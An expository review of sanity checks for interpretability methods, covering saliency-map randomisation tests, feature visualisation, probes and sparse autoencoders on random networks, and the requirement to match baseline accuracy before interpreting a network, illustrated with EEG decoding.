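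They scored the similarity of two maps in four ways. The first two use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which the maps rank the pixels, once with signed scores and once with absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the mean, variance and covariance of the maps patch by patch. The fourth correlates the directions of the edges in the two maps. To calibrate the scores, they compared real maps with random noise over 50 images. Every average was below 0.005 in absolute value, so scores well above that indicate shared structure.

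The shuffled-label test uses the kind of memorising network that Zhang and colleagues had studied. Adebayo and colleagues trained the small networks on permuted labels until they fit more than 95% of those labels. Their accuracy on test images was no better than chance, while the same networks trained on true labels reached about 99% on digits. The researchers then compared the two versions' maps for the same test images. If an explanation stays the same when the diagnoses in the training data are randomly reassigned among scans, it can't have explained how scans relate to diagnoses.

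| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into separate pieces |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Outline stays visible, signs are scrambled | Outline stays visible, signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | No visible change | Some change, but most of the digit is still highlighted |

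In tests by Adebayo and colleagues, the gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. For example, when applied to a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps whether the network's weights were trained or completely random.

That result needs correcting because Sixt and colleagues got different maps for guided backpropagation and confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the maps identical when early layers were randomised. The X-ray comparison randomised every layer, so the bug may have affected it too. The finding that randomising the last layers leaves the map unchanged still holds, since Sixt and colleagues reproduced it. It also fits the theory better than complete insensitivity would, because Nie and colleagues had seen the map blur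 when they randomised only the first convolutional layer.

Whether integrated gradients appears sensitive to a network's weights depends on how the similarity between heatmaps is measured. An earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), reported that networks with random and learned weights give similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly objected that the similarity was an artefact. The rank correlation on images of digits was nearly 1, but it used absolute values and included the black background, where both maps are zero by construction. Even two random positive vectors have a rank correlation above 0.8 if half their entries are zero in the same places.

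Leaving out the black pixels brought the correlation down to about 0.4 as soon as the top layer was randomised. Two random vectors, each multiplied by the same digit, correlate at 0.424, so the remaining similarity came entirely from the input. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero. In their later paper, Adebayo and colleagues also report that signed correlations fall to zero almost at once, but add that a bird in the photograph is still visible in the map after several stages of randomisation. The scores therefore depend on the weights, but someone looking at the usual heatmap would not notice. Sundararajan and Taly suggest displaying positive and negative scores separately, but concede that nobody knows how viewers would interpret the difference.

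### What a pass proves

Passing a randomization test shows only that the heatmap depends on the network's weights, or on the labels it was trained on. A program could use the weights to seed a random number generator and return the resulting noise as a heatmap. Any change to the weights would change the map completely, so the program would get a perfect score while explaining nothing. A failure is more informative, since a map that stays the same while the network's behaviour changes can't help anyone debug that behaviour. But this holds only if the behaviour has changed and the maps ought to look different, and critics have questioned both conditions.

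Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, question whether the maps ought to differ. An MNIST image contains nothing but a digit. A correct explanation of a trained network highlights the digit, and a random network may respond mainly to the digit too, so the two maps can be alike without any fault in the method. ImageNet photographs mostly show one centred object and could have the same effect. Yona and Greenfeld treat the task as a confounder, a variable that influences both the trained network and the images on which people test the method. They therefore average the difference between the maps over several tasks $t$:

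$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x;M_t) - S(x;M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t \mid X=x)$$

Here $S$ is the saliency map, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is a random one.

They then built tasks in which the right answer depended on only part of the image. In the first, the network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In the second, each image contained a digit and a drawn shape, and one network learned to identify the digit and another the shape. In the third, each image showed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. In each case, the trained network's guided backpropagation map clearly differed from the random network's. On the paired photographs, where the trained network was about 77% accurate, its map highlighted the espresso and left out the baboon.

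So guided backpropagation can reveal something a network has learned. The theory of Nie and colleagues allows for this, since trained convolutional layers determine which patches survive, and a network whose task doesn't depend on baboons could learn to filter them out. But Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks, not maps for different classes within one network, which is where the theory predicts failure. Their modified test is also easier to pass, because a clear difference on one task is enough. They acknowledge that it may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

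In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) ask whether randomising a network's weights changes its behaviour enough. They noticed that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP score badly on weight-randomisation tests but do better than gradient methods in occlusion tests. In the occlusion tests, they blurred the 30 regions that a map ranked highest and measured how far the network's score for the class fell. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three classifiers.

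Part of their explanation is that SSIM rewards noise. For each patch of two maps $A$ and $B$, it multiplies two factors. One compares the average scores, and the other is

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B) + \epsilon}{\mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. If one map is unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and this factor nearly vanishes, which brings SSIM close to zero. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise to begin with, so they look very sensitive to the weights in this test.

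Randomising from the top also leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map must leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Strong activations in the lower layers also tend to remain influential. Binder and colleagues proved that if the activations in one group are at least ten times as large as those in another group with the same number of activations, random weights have at most about a 3% chance of making the weaker group contribute more. In ResNet-34, many layers have a skip connection, which carries a copy of the activations around the layer. Randomising one such layer near the top left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should hardly change.

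Binder and colleagues accept that new weights should change an explanation. They recommend treating the test of this principle as pass or fail, and object to using similarity scores to rank methods that have already passed. Their own occlusion test also has weaknesses. It uses blurred images, which they admit are unnatural inputs. And when a photograph contains a single object, a map that outlines that object for every class will do well, so high scores don't show that guided backpropagation is sensitive to the class. Guided backpropagation also still redraws the photograph when all the weights are random, which can't be explained by lower layers keeping their trained weights.

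Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) later tried to repair the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the network from the bottom up and reduced noise by averaging the maps of 50 slightly altered copies of each image. The gradient methods lost only a little of their advantage. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

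Their other version measures how disordered the scores in each map are, using the entropy of their histogram, instead of comparing pairs of maps. It then calculates how much this entropy rises when all the weights are made random. None of the ten methods they tested was consistently best, and none gave maps for a random network that were as disordered as random scores. This version assumes that a faithful map of a random network should be more complex than one of a trained network. That seems reasonable, but a method could also produce a more complex map by reproducing more of the photograph, as guided backpropagation does on random weights.

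The outcome also depends on the network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran the tests on three networks that locate objects in photographs, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*. They rated changes in the maps by eye on six criteria, such as whether a map from random weights still highlighted only the object of interest. In EfficientDet-D0, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients both did well, scoring 7. In the older Faster R-CNN, integrated gradients scored 5 and guided backpropagation scored 1, partly because it produced a checkerboard pattern that kept SSIM high even when the pattern moved. The scores are rough because they come from only 15 images. Guided backpropagation did well in EfficientDet-D0 because that network contains no ReLUs, so the method has nothing to modify and reduces to the plain gradient.

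The original test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces an image classifier designed to be easier to interpret, and supports its saliency maps with top-down randomisation and absolute rank correlations. The low similarity it reports rules out a fixed edge detector, but doesn't establish that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, although the paper suggests it does.

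### Image priors in feature visualisation

Feature visualisation starts without a photograph, so there is no input for it to redraw. The structure can come from the optimiser instead. In its usual form, the procedure looks for the image

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\big]$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation of the chosen unit, $R(x)$ is a penalty on images that look unnatural, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Only $a$ depends on the network's weights, so a very strong penalty, or a generator that can produce only lifelike pictures, will give a lifelike picture for any unit, including one with random weights. A direct check would be to run the same optimiser with the same penalty on an untrained copy of the network. Any smoothness, texture or object-like shape that appears in both sets of pictures is then no evidence of learning.

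The method has improved mostly through changes to $R$. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) observe in *Don't trust your eyes* that better priors have made feature visualisations more intuitively appealing, but that hardly anyone had tested whether the pictures were reliable. They tested this on a trained Inception-V1 classifier, using pictures made for the units that each stand for one class. If the picture for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The synthetic pictures scored around 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, where the activations for a "cat" picture were no more similar to those for photographs of cats than to those for photographs of aeroplanes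 or pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that the pictures need not reflect the network's behaviour. Synthetic images differ so much from photographs that a small classifier told them apart with 99.49% accuracy. The researchers wired this classifier into the network so that a unit responded to feathers in photographs but followed a different signal during visualisation. They could make the units display any image they chose, including the *Mona Lisa*, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, they made all 512 units of one layer give nearly the same picture with no loss of accuracy.

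Nobody would expect such wiring to arise in ordinary training, but the weakness it exploits is general. A feature visualisation shows approximately where a unit's activation is highest, and we can infer very little about a function's other values from the location of its maximum. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing exactly which images give the highest and lowest activation isn't enough to reliably predict whether a new image's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. They recommend using feature visualisations alongside real images from the dataset to form hypotheses, and using other methods to confirm them.

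## What probes and sparse autoencoders find in random language models

Probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can produce convincing results on a language model with random weights. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding, and passes these vectors through its layers. Even if every weight is random, a given token starts from the same vector each time it appears, and both probes and SAEs can pick up that regularity.

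### Probes on random encoders

Suppose researchers want to find out whether a layer of a language model represents parts of speech. They train a probe on the layer's activations to label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. On new text, the probe gets 95% of the labels right. They might get a similar result from a random encoder, a copy of the model with random weights, because random layers keep most of the information in their input. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a random square matrix $W$, a linear probe with weights $v$ computes

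$$v^T(Wx) = (W^Tv)^Tx$$

$W$ almost certainly has an inverse, so some $v$ can reproduce any linear probe on the input. A ReLU destroys some information, but it also creates non-linear combinations of the inputs, which can make a property easier to read. This is probably why Alain and Bengio's probes on handwritten digits improved across random layers.

The probe also learns from its own training labels. Most English words have one usual part of speech, so a table listing each word's usual part of speech would label roughly nine in ten words correctly. With enough labelled text, a probe can learn such a table from any layer that gives different words different vectors.

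In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measure how well a probe can do by memorising words. They give each distinct word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "dog" might always count as a verb and "run" as a preposition. A probe can only get these labels right by memorising each word's label. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

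Suppose a linear probe gets 95% on parts of speech and 70% on random labels, while a probe with a hidden layer gets 96% and 91%. Their selectivities, the differences between the two accuracies, are 25 and 5 percentage points. The probe with the hidden layer is slightly more accurate on parts of speech, but it memorises labels so well that its accuracy is weak evidence about the language model.

Now suppose the researchers keep the model's trained embeddings but make all the layers above them random, and the linear probe gets 92% on the real task and 70% on the control task. The selectivity is 22 points, almost as high as before, because the trained embeddings already place nouns near other nouns. The control task measures how much the probe could have memorised, so the researchers still need the random encoder to see that training the layers added only three points of accuracy.

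Hewitt and Liang found that commonly used probes had low selectivity on ELMo, an early language model. Probes on ELMo's first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on its second layer, but the second-layer probes were much more selective. Accuracy alone therefore couldn't show which layer represents parts of speech better.

### How researchers train and score a sparse autoencoder

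An SAE needs no labels. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. In its basic form, an SAE turns each activation vector $x$ into a longer vector $z$ and then tries to rebuild $x$ from it:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

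Each entry of $z$ is a latent, one item in the SAE's dictionary. Its row in $W_{\text{enc}}$, the encoder, determines when it is active, and its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, the decoder, is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Training lowers the loss

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

where the first part penalises poor reconstruction and the second keeps most latents at zero. Many later designs drop the second part and simply keep the $k$ largest latents, setting the rest to zero.

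Neither part of the loss depends on whether the latents mean anything. Bricken and colleagues looked for a measure for SAEs as simple as held-out accuracy is for classifiers, but found nothing satisfactory. Researchers therefore rely on indirect measures. One is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average activation.

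Automated interpretability scoring measures whether the latents make sense. A language model reads passages in which a latent is most active and writes a short description, such as "sentiment terms". A model then uses the description to predict where the latent is active in new passages. The better its predictions, the higher the score.

EleutherAI, a research group that develops such scoring methods, warns that using random passages as counterexamples is a weak test of whether a description is too broad. Suppose a latent responds to "papers" only when the word means academic articles. The description "the word papers" is too broad, but it would still score almost perfectly because random passages rarely contain the word in any sense.

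### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a version of the saliency-map randomisation tests for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They used models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models, and trained SAEs on five versions of each.

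| Version | Layers | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | Random, as they were before training | Random, as they were before training |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained ones |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Trained |
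| Noise control | Trained | A new random vector each time a token appears |

The SAEs worked on the residual stream, the vector for each token that every layer adds its output to. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as this vector has dimensions, and kept 32 of them active at a time. Heap and colleagues drew 100 latents from each SAE and scored them by fuzzing. In this method, software marks certain tokens in a passage, and a language model judges from a description of the latent whether those tokens activate it. The score is the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

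In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Reconstruction was also broadly similar for the trained and random versions. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Repeating part of the experiment with SAEs trained on ten times as much text gave similar results.

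The interpretability score also did not expose a badly designed SAE. On the one-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues trained an SAE with only twice as many latents as the activations have dimensions, and with four latents active at a time. It reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard SAE, but its latents got similar scores.

### Features for single tokens

The random models' latents differed from the trained model's in content. Heap and colleagues measured this with token entropy. For each latent, they took the passages that activated it most and calculated the share $p_t$ of its total activation that fell on each token $t$. The entropy is

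$$H = -\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

in bits. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3.

In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it tended to stay low. Entropy was also high in the noise control, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of quality. The difference was clearest when Heap and colleagues plotted each latent's entropy against its score. In the random models, latents that responded to many tokens tended to have poor descriptions. Only the trained model also had latents that responded to many different tokens and were still described well.

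For example, in one random version of the largest model, a latent sampled from layer 20 responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". In another random version, a latent at layer 28 responded to the letters "lat" in a web address of the *Los Angeles Times*, in "superlativeness" and in the surname Dovlatov. The description of that latent mentioned nouns and adjectives "found in various contexts" but not the letters. In the trained model, by contrast, a latent at layer 8 responded to "Development" and "Authority" in the names of economic development bodies.

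A random model can produce features for single tokens without learning anything about language. The token "Stark" always has the same embedding, and each layer adds to this vector rather than replacing it, so traces of the embedding can survive into the later layers. These traces are sparse because each position in the text holds only one token, and an SAE with enough latents can have one latent for each common token. The noise control removes this structure by giving "Stark" a new vector every time. An SAE on a random model can therefore be faithful, since the activations depend on the token, but its features reflect the input text and the architecture rather than anything the model learned.

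SAE researchers gave much the same explanation in an online discussion of the paper, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One commenter argued that features for single tokens are the easiest to score, because a judge only has to look for the token. The commenter also cited a trained model's latent that responded to a token's position in the text, and said that no SAE on a random transformer would find such a feature. Another commenter would "strongly bet" that SAE features from random networks are of much lower quality, and blamed the evaluation methods for the similar scores. Heap and colleagues largely agree in the current version of the paper. They changed the title from *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers* to one about the metrics, and they say they do not claim that SAEs fail to capture what trained models learn.

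### Why random networks have sparse structure

Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses about where the sparse structure comes from. Both involve superposition, in which a vector represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at a time. The first hypothesis is that the token embeddings already have this structure and random layers preserve it. Suppose the input is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ holds the sparse features, the columns of $D$ are their directions, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

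$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

$Wx$ contains the same sparse features as $x$, but in new directions, so an SAE that could find them in $x$ may also find them in $Wx$, even if $W$ is random.

The other hypothesis is that random layers amplify sparse structure or even create it. To test this, they generated data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time, and passed it through a random two-layer network. They also passed Gaussian noise, which has no sparse features, through the network. They then trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs and compared how sparse the codes were at a given explained variance.

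The SAEs needed far fewer active latents for inputs with sparse features than for noise inputs. This difference nearly disappeared for the outputs, because the random network had made the noise easier to code sparsely. A random network also made word vectors easier to code sparsely, whether they were real or Gaussian imitations. These results support amplification, but the measure is indirect, since it shows how efficiently an SAE can compress the outputs, not whether it finds real features in them. Heap and colleagues leave open which hypothesis explains the results in language models.

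Two earlier experiments found clear differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a random version of their one-layer model. According to the passage quoted in the online discussion, many of its features responded to single tokens such as "span" or "file", and others to seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or computer code. The researchers could not make sense of the features that responded to more than one token. Automated scores also distinguished the trained version from the random one, which fits Heap and colleagues' finding that the gap is larger in small models.

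In the other experiment, *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (2024), Karvonen and colleagues found much more meaningful structure in transformers trained on chess games than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because language and chess have different statistics. A rare concept in language often has its own rare word, while a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. The evaluation may also matter, because the chess experiment tested the latents against known facts about the board, and a latent for a single move would usually give little information about where all the pieces stand.

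### Random parts inside the sparse autoencoder

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used fully trained language models and made parts of the SAE random. Its results are therefore about how much the SAE learns about a trained model, not whether an untrained model can look interpretable.

They began with synthetic data because the true features of a language model are unknown. They created 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated vectors that each combined about 20 of them. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, matching the synthetic data. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

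When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. But BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common, while TopK recovered 43%. Given the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features should account for about 55% of all activity, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data from those alone.

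The autoencoders could reconstruct the data well without finding even the common features. When all features were equally common, the same three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (BatchTopK found three out of 3,200). They could do this because, with so many directions to choose from in only 100 dimensions, some combination of 20 will come fairly close to almost any vector. The features were recoverable, since TopK found 99.9% of them in the same setting.

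K-means, a much simpler method than an SAE, can also reconstruct real activations well. It sorts activation vectors into clusters and represents each vector by the centre of its cluster, which is equivalent to having one active latent at a time. In *stefanhex's shortform*, a series of forum posts, K-means explained 72–87% of the variance. High explained variance may therefore show only that the activations form clusters.

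On real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

- A **frozen decoder** keeps its random directions throughout training, so the SAE can learn only when to use each one.
- A **soft-frozen decoder** can move each direction a little, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- A **frozen encoder** keeps the random weights that determine what activates each latent, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

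They scored each SAE on reconstruction, automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. For sparse probing, they picked the single latent that best separated two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and trained a probe on that latent alone. For causal editing, they replaced some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checked whether the model now placed Paris in Japan but still gave French as the language spoken there. The causal editing score averages how well the edit changes the chosen fact and how well it leaves other facts unchanged.

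In the headline comparisons, restricted sparse autoencoders (SAEs) score 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But the restricted scores don't all come from the same version. The table shows averages over three runs for the BatchTopK design at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
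|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder comes close to the trained SAE on probing but does badly on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. No restricted version matches the trained SAE on everything, and all of them do clearly worse when the probe can use five latents.

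The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random, because each latent can take on a substantial learned component. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to some other direction, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature having a similarity of at least 0.8 to any starting vector is below $10^{-315}$, which makes a close match practically impossible but still allows a partial one. Requiring a similarity of 0.95 lowered the editing score only to 0.68, though this still allows a similarity of about 0.3 to a learned direction.

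Interpretability scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. The soft-frozen version has a fully trained encoder, so its score of 0.88 for BatchTopK is not very surprising. The frozen encoder is a harder test, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. An earlier study, *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, had also compared SAE features with random directions in a trained model. The SAE features were more interpretable, even when the random directions were given an activation threshold too. Some latents with random encoders still have clear descriptions, because the activations of a trained model contain so much structure that some random directions happen to line up with part of it.

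Korznikov and colleagues explain the probing results similarly. With tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with a given concept by chance. But if the probe also does well on new texts, the correlation holds beyond the original sample, so the random direction does carry information about the concept. That information came from the language model's training or was already in the input text.

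The editing score can be almost meaningless at some layers. An edit that changed nothing would score 0.5, the average of 0 for changing the chosen fact and 1 for leaving the others alone. At layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, fully trained SAEs scored only about 0.53. One restricted SAE at that layer had evidently failed to train, since it explained none of the variance and had a probing accuracy of exactly 50%, but it still scored 0.485 for editing.

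### How far the scores track real features

Across all the layers and models Korznikov and colleagues tested, the fully trained SAE was significantly better than the restricted versions in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of the 30 comparisons of probing with one latent, and 20 of the 30 comparisons of editing. With only three runs per SAE, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

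Some of the scores are also too noisy to show small differences. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, using the same layer of Gemma. Chanin calculated from the spread that two single scores must differ by at least 0.035 for probing with one latent, or 0.016 for automated interpretability, to indicate a real difference. The probing gap of 0.03 could therefore be noise, while the interpretability gap of 0.03 probably reflects a small real advantage for the trained SAE. The comparison is rough because the two studies did not score interpretability in exactly the same way. Using 113 sets of labelled texts instead of five cut the probing threshold to 0.004, so the larger test might reveal a gap that the usual one misses.

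Chanin also checked the scores on synthetic data, where the true features are known. Probing scores mostly rose with the share of true features an SAE had captured, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87, so they carry some information. Another standard test measures how well removing certain latents corrects a biased classifier. On that test, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. With some settings, the test score on a real language model fell as the SAE trained, which would suggest that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

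Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated the synthetic data for *SynthSAEBench* from 16,384 features with some of the correlations and hierarchies expected in language. For instance, "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. They treated each SAE latent as a detector for its closest true feature and calculated its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses into one number with a maximum of 1. The best SAE design averaged about 0.88, while probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97, so the activations contained information that the SAEs failed to extract. They attribute this failure to the design and training of SAEs, because the data was built so that features are directions, as SAEs assume.

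When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, so that the features' directions overlapped more, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance but matched fewer of the true features. They were overfitting, and measuring reconstruction alone would have missed it. These SAEs choose their latents one after another, which gives them more freedom to fit accidental overlaps.

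Results for the same design can also differ between studies. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best of the five designs they tested, but Korznikov and colleagues found that they did worst of four on the same benchmark. The two studies used different training settings and measures of recovery, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the design itself.

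An SAE can also reconstruct activations well while still being poorly trained. In one of Korznikov and colleagues' runs, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, against 0.86 at the end, but most decoder vectors were still close to their random starting points. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* followed SAE training for longer, on a small transformer trained on the 113-hour clock task. The reconstruction loss levelled off by the 20th pass through the data. At that point, SAEs trained from different random starts had dictionaries no more alike than random ones, and their similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 passes, to 2.44 times the random level. Anyone who stops training when reconstruction stops improving may therefore interpret latents that another run would not reproduce.

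## Matching the best known accuracy before interpreting a network

A scientist who wants to use a network to learn about data first needs to know whether the network has learned enough. Nobody knows the best possible accuracy for most tasks, so the accuracy requirement compares the network with a strong existing method instead. Under this rule, researchers interpret the network's visualisations only once it matches that method's accuracy on held-out data.

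### Why falling short matters

Suppose an established method gets 82% of held-out cases right and a network gets 75%. The established method is then right and the network wrong in at least 7% of the cases. Unless this is due to chance, the data contain some pattern that the network doesn't use, and no explanation of the network can reveal that pattern.

With squared error, the comparison also gives a minimum for how far the network is from the truth. Let $R(f)$ be the expected squared error of a predictor $f$, let $m$ again be the best possible predictor, and let $\hat m$ be the network. The network's error is the error that even $m$ makes, plus the network's distance from $m$:

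$$R(\hat m) = R(m) + \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat m(X) - m(X))^2\big]$$

An established method $b$ can't beat $m$, so $R(b) \ge R(m)$ and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat m(X) - m(X))^2\big] \ge R(\hat m) - R(b)$$

In the example of the pupils' grades, the network had an error of 8.9, compared with 16.0 for the linear model. The linear model's predictions must therefore differ from the best possible ones by an average of at least about 7.1 squared grade points.

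The bound works in only one direction. If the two methods have the same error, its right-hand side is zero, but both could still be far from the best predictor. Matching a known method removes one reason for distrust, and how much this helps depends on how good the known method is.

A fixed threshold such as 90% would not be a good substitute for the best known accuracy, because the highest achievable accuracy differs between tasks. If an outcome is partly random, even the best predictor may be right only 60% of the time, and a network that reaches 60% may have learned everything there is to learn. On handwritten digits, ordinary networks reach about 99%, so one that gets 90% has missed a lot.

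The idea that interpretation depends on accuracy is older than deep learning. Breiman (2001) described two cultures in statistics. One assumes a model of the process that produced the data and checks it with goodness-of-fit tests. The other treats that process as unknown and judges a model by its predictive accuracy. Breiman argued that a model that predicts poorly can lead to questionable conclusions about the process. Murdoch and colleagues write that if a model approximates the relationships in the data poorly, "any information extracted from the model is unlikely to be accurate".

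*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) makes the case most explicitly, calling high predictive performance "necessary but insufficient" for reliable explanation. It reviewed 181 papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that about 42.5% treated explanations of a model as evidence about the data. "Necessary" is slightly too strong, since Swaroop recovered the rule of addition from networks that did worse than chance on held-out sums, although Swaroop knew which rule to look for.

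### Decoding movements from brain signals

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for EEG decoding and visualization*, Schirrmeister, Springenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks to identify which movement a person was making or imagining from a few seconds of this signal. They compared accuracy before visualising, in line with the accuracy requirement, though they don't state that requirement as a rule.

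In one of the two main datasets, nine people imagined moving their left hand, right hand, feet or tongue. In the other, 14 people moved their left hand, right hand or feet, or rested. Guessing would give 25% accuracy in both.

Schirrmeister and colleagues compared their networks with filter bank common spatial patterns (FBCSP), a method that had won several competitions, including one on the first of these datasets. FBCSP splits the signal into frequency bands. In each band it finds weighted combinations of electrodes whose power, the strength of the oscillation, differs most between the movements. A classifier then predicts the movement from the power of these combinations. Schirrmeister and colleagues first checked their own version of FBCSP. It reached 67.6% accuracy on the first dataset, against 67.0% in earlier published work, so their baseline was well built.

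The table shows FBCSP's average accuracy over both datasets and the difference in percentage points for each network. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Method | All frequencies | Frequencies below 4 Hz removed |
|---|---|---|
| FBCSP | 82.1% | 81.9% |
| Deep network (5 layers) | +1.9* | +1.2 |
| Shallow network (2 layers) | +1.1 | +3.4* |
| Residual network (31 layers) | −1.1 | −3.5* |
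| Residual network, retrained later | +2.2 | −0.4 |

The deep network reached its 84.0% only with three techniques that were fairly new at the time. During training, batch normalisation keeps activations in a stable range, and dropout switches off random units to make memorising harder. Exponential linear units (ELUs) replace the ReLU's flat zero for negative inputs with a smooth curve. Without these techniques, the deep network was significantly worse than FBCSP, whether or not the low frequencies were included. Anyone who had trained that version without an FBCSP result for comparison could easily have mistaken its accuracy for the highest that such noisy signals allow.

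The residual network shows that poor training can cause a shortfall in accuracy. In *Decoding Movement-Related Brain Activity*, a chapter of a later thesis, Schirrmeister retrained the network with smaller initial weights and an updated training procedure. Its accuracy rose from 1.1 points below FBCSP's to 2.2 points above, and its deficit without low frequencies shrank from 3.5 points to 0.4, so the architecture was capable of matching FBCSP. These results don't show how much the network's explanations would have changed.

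### Brain maps with and without the network

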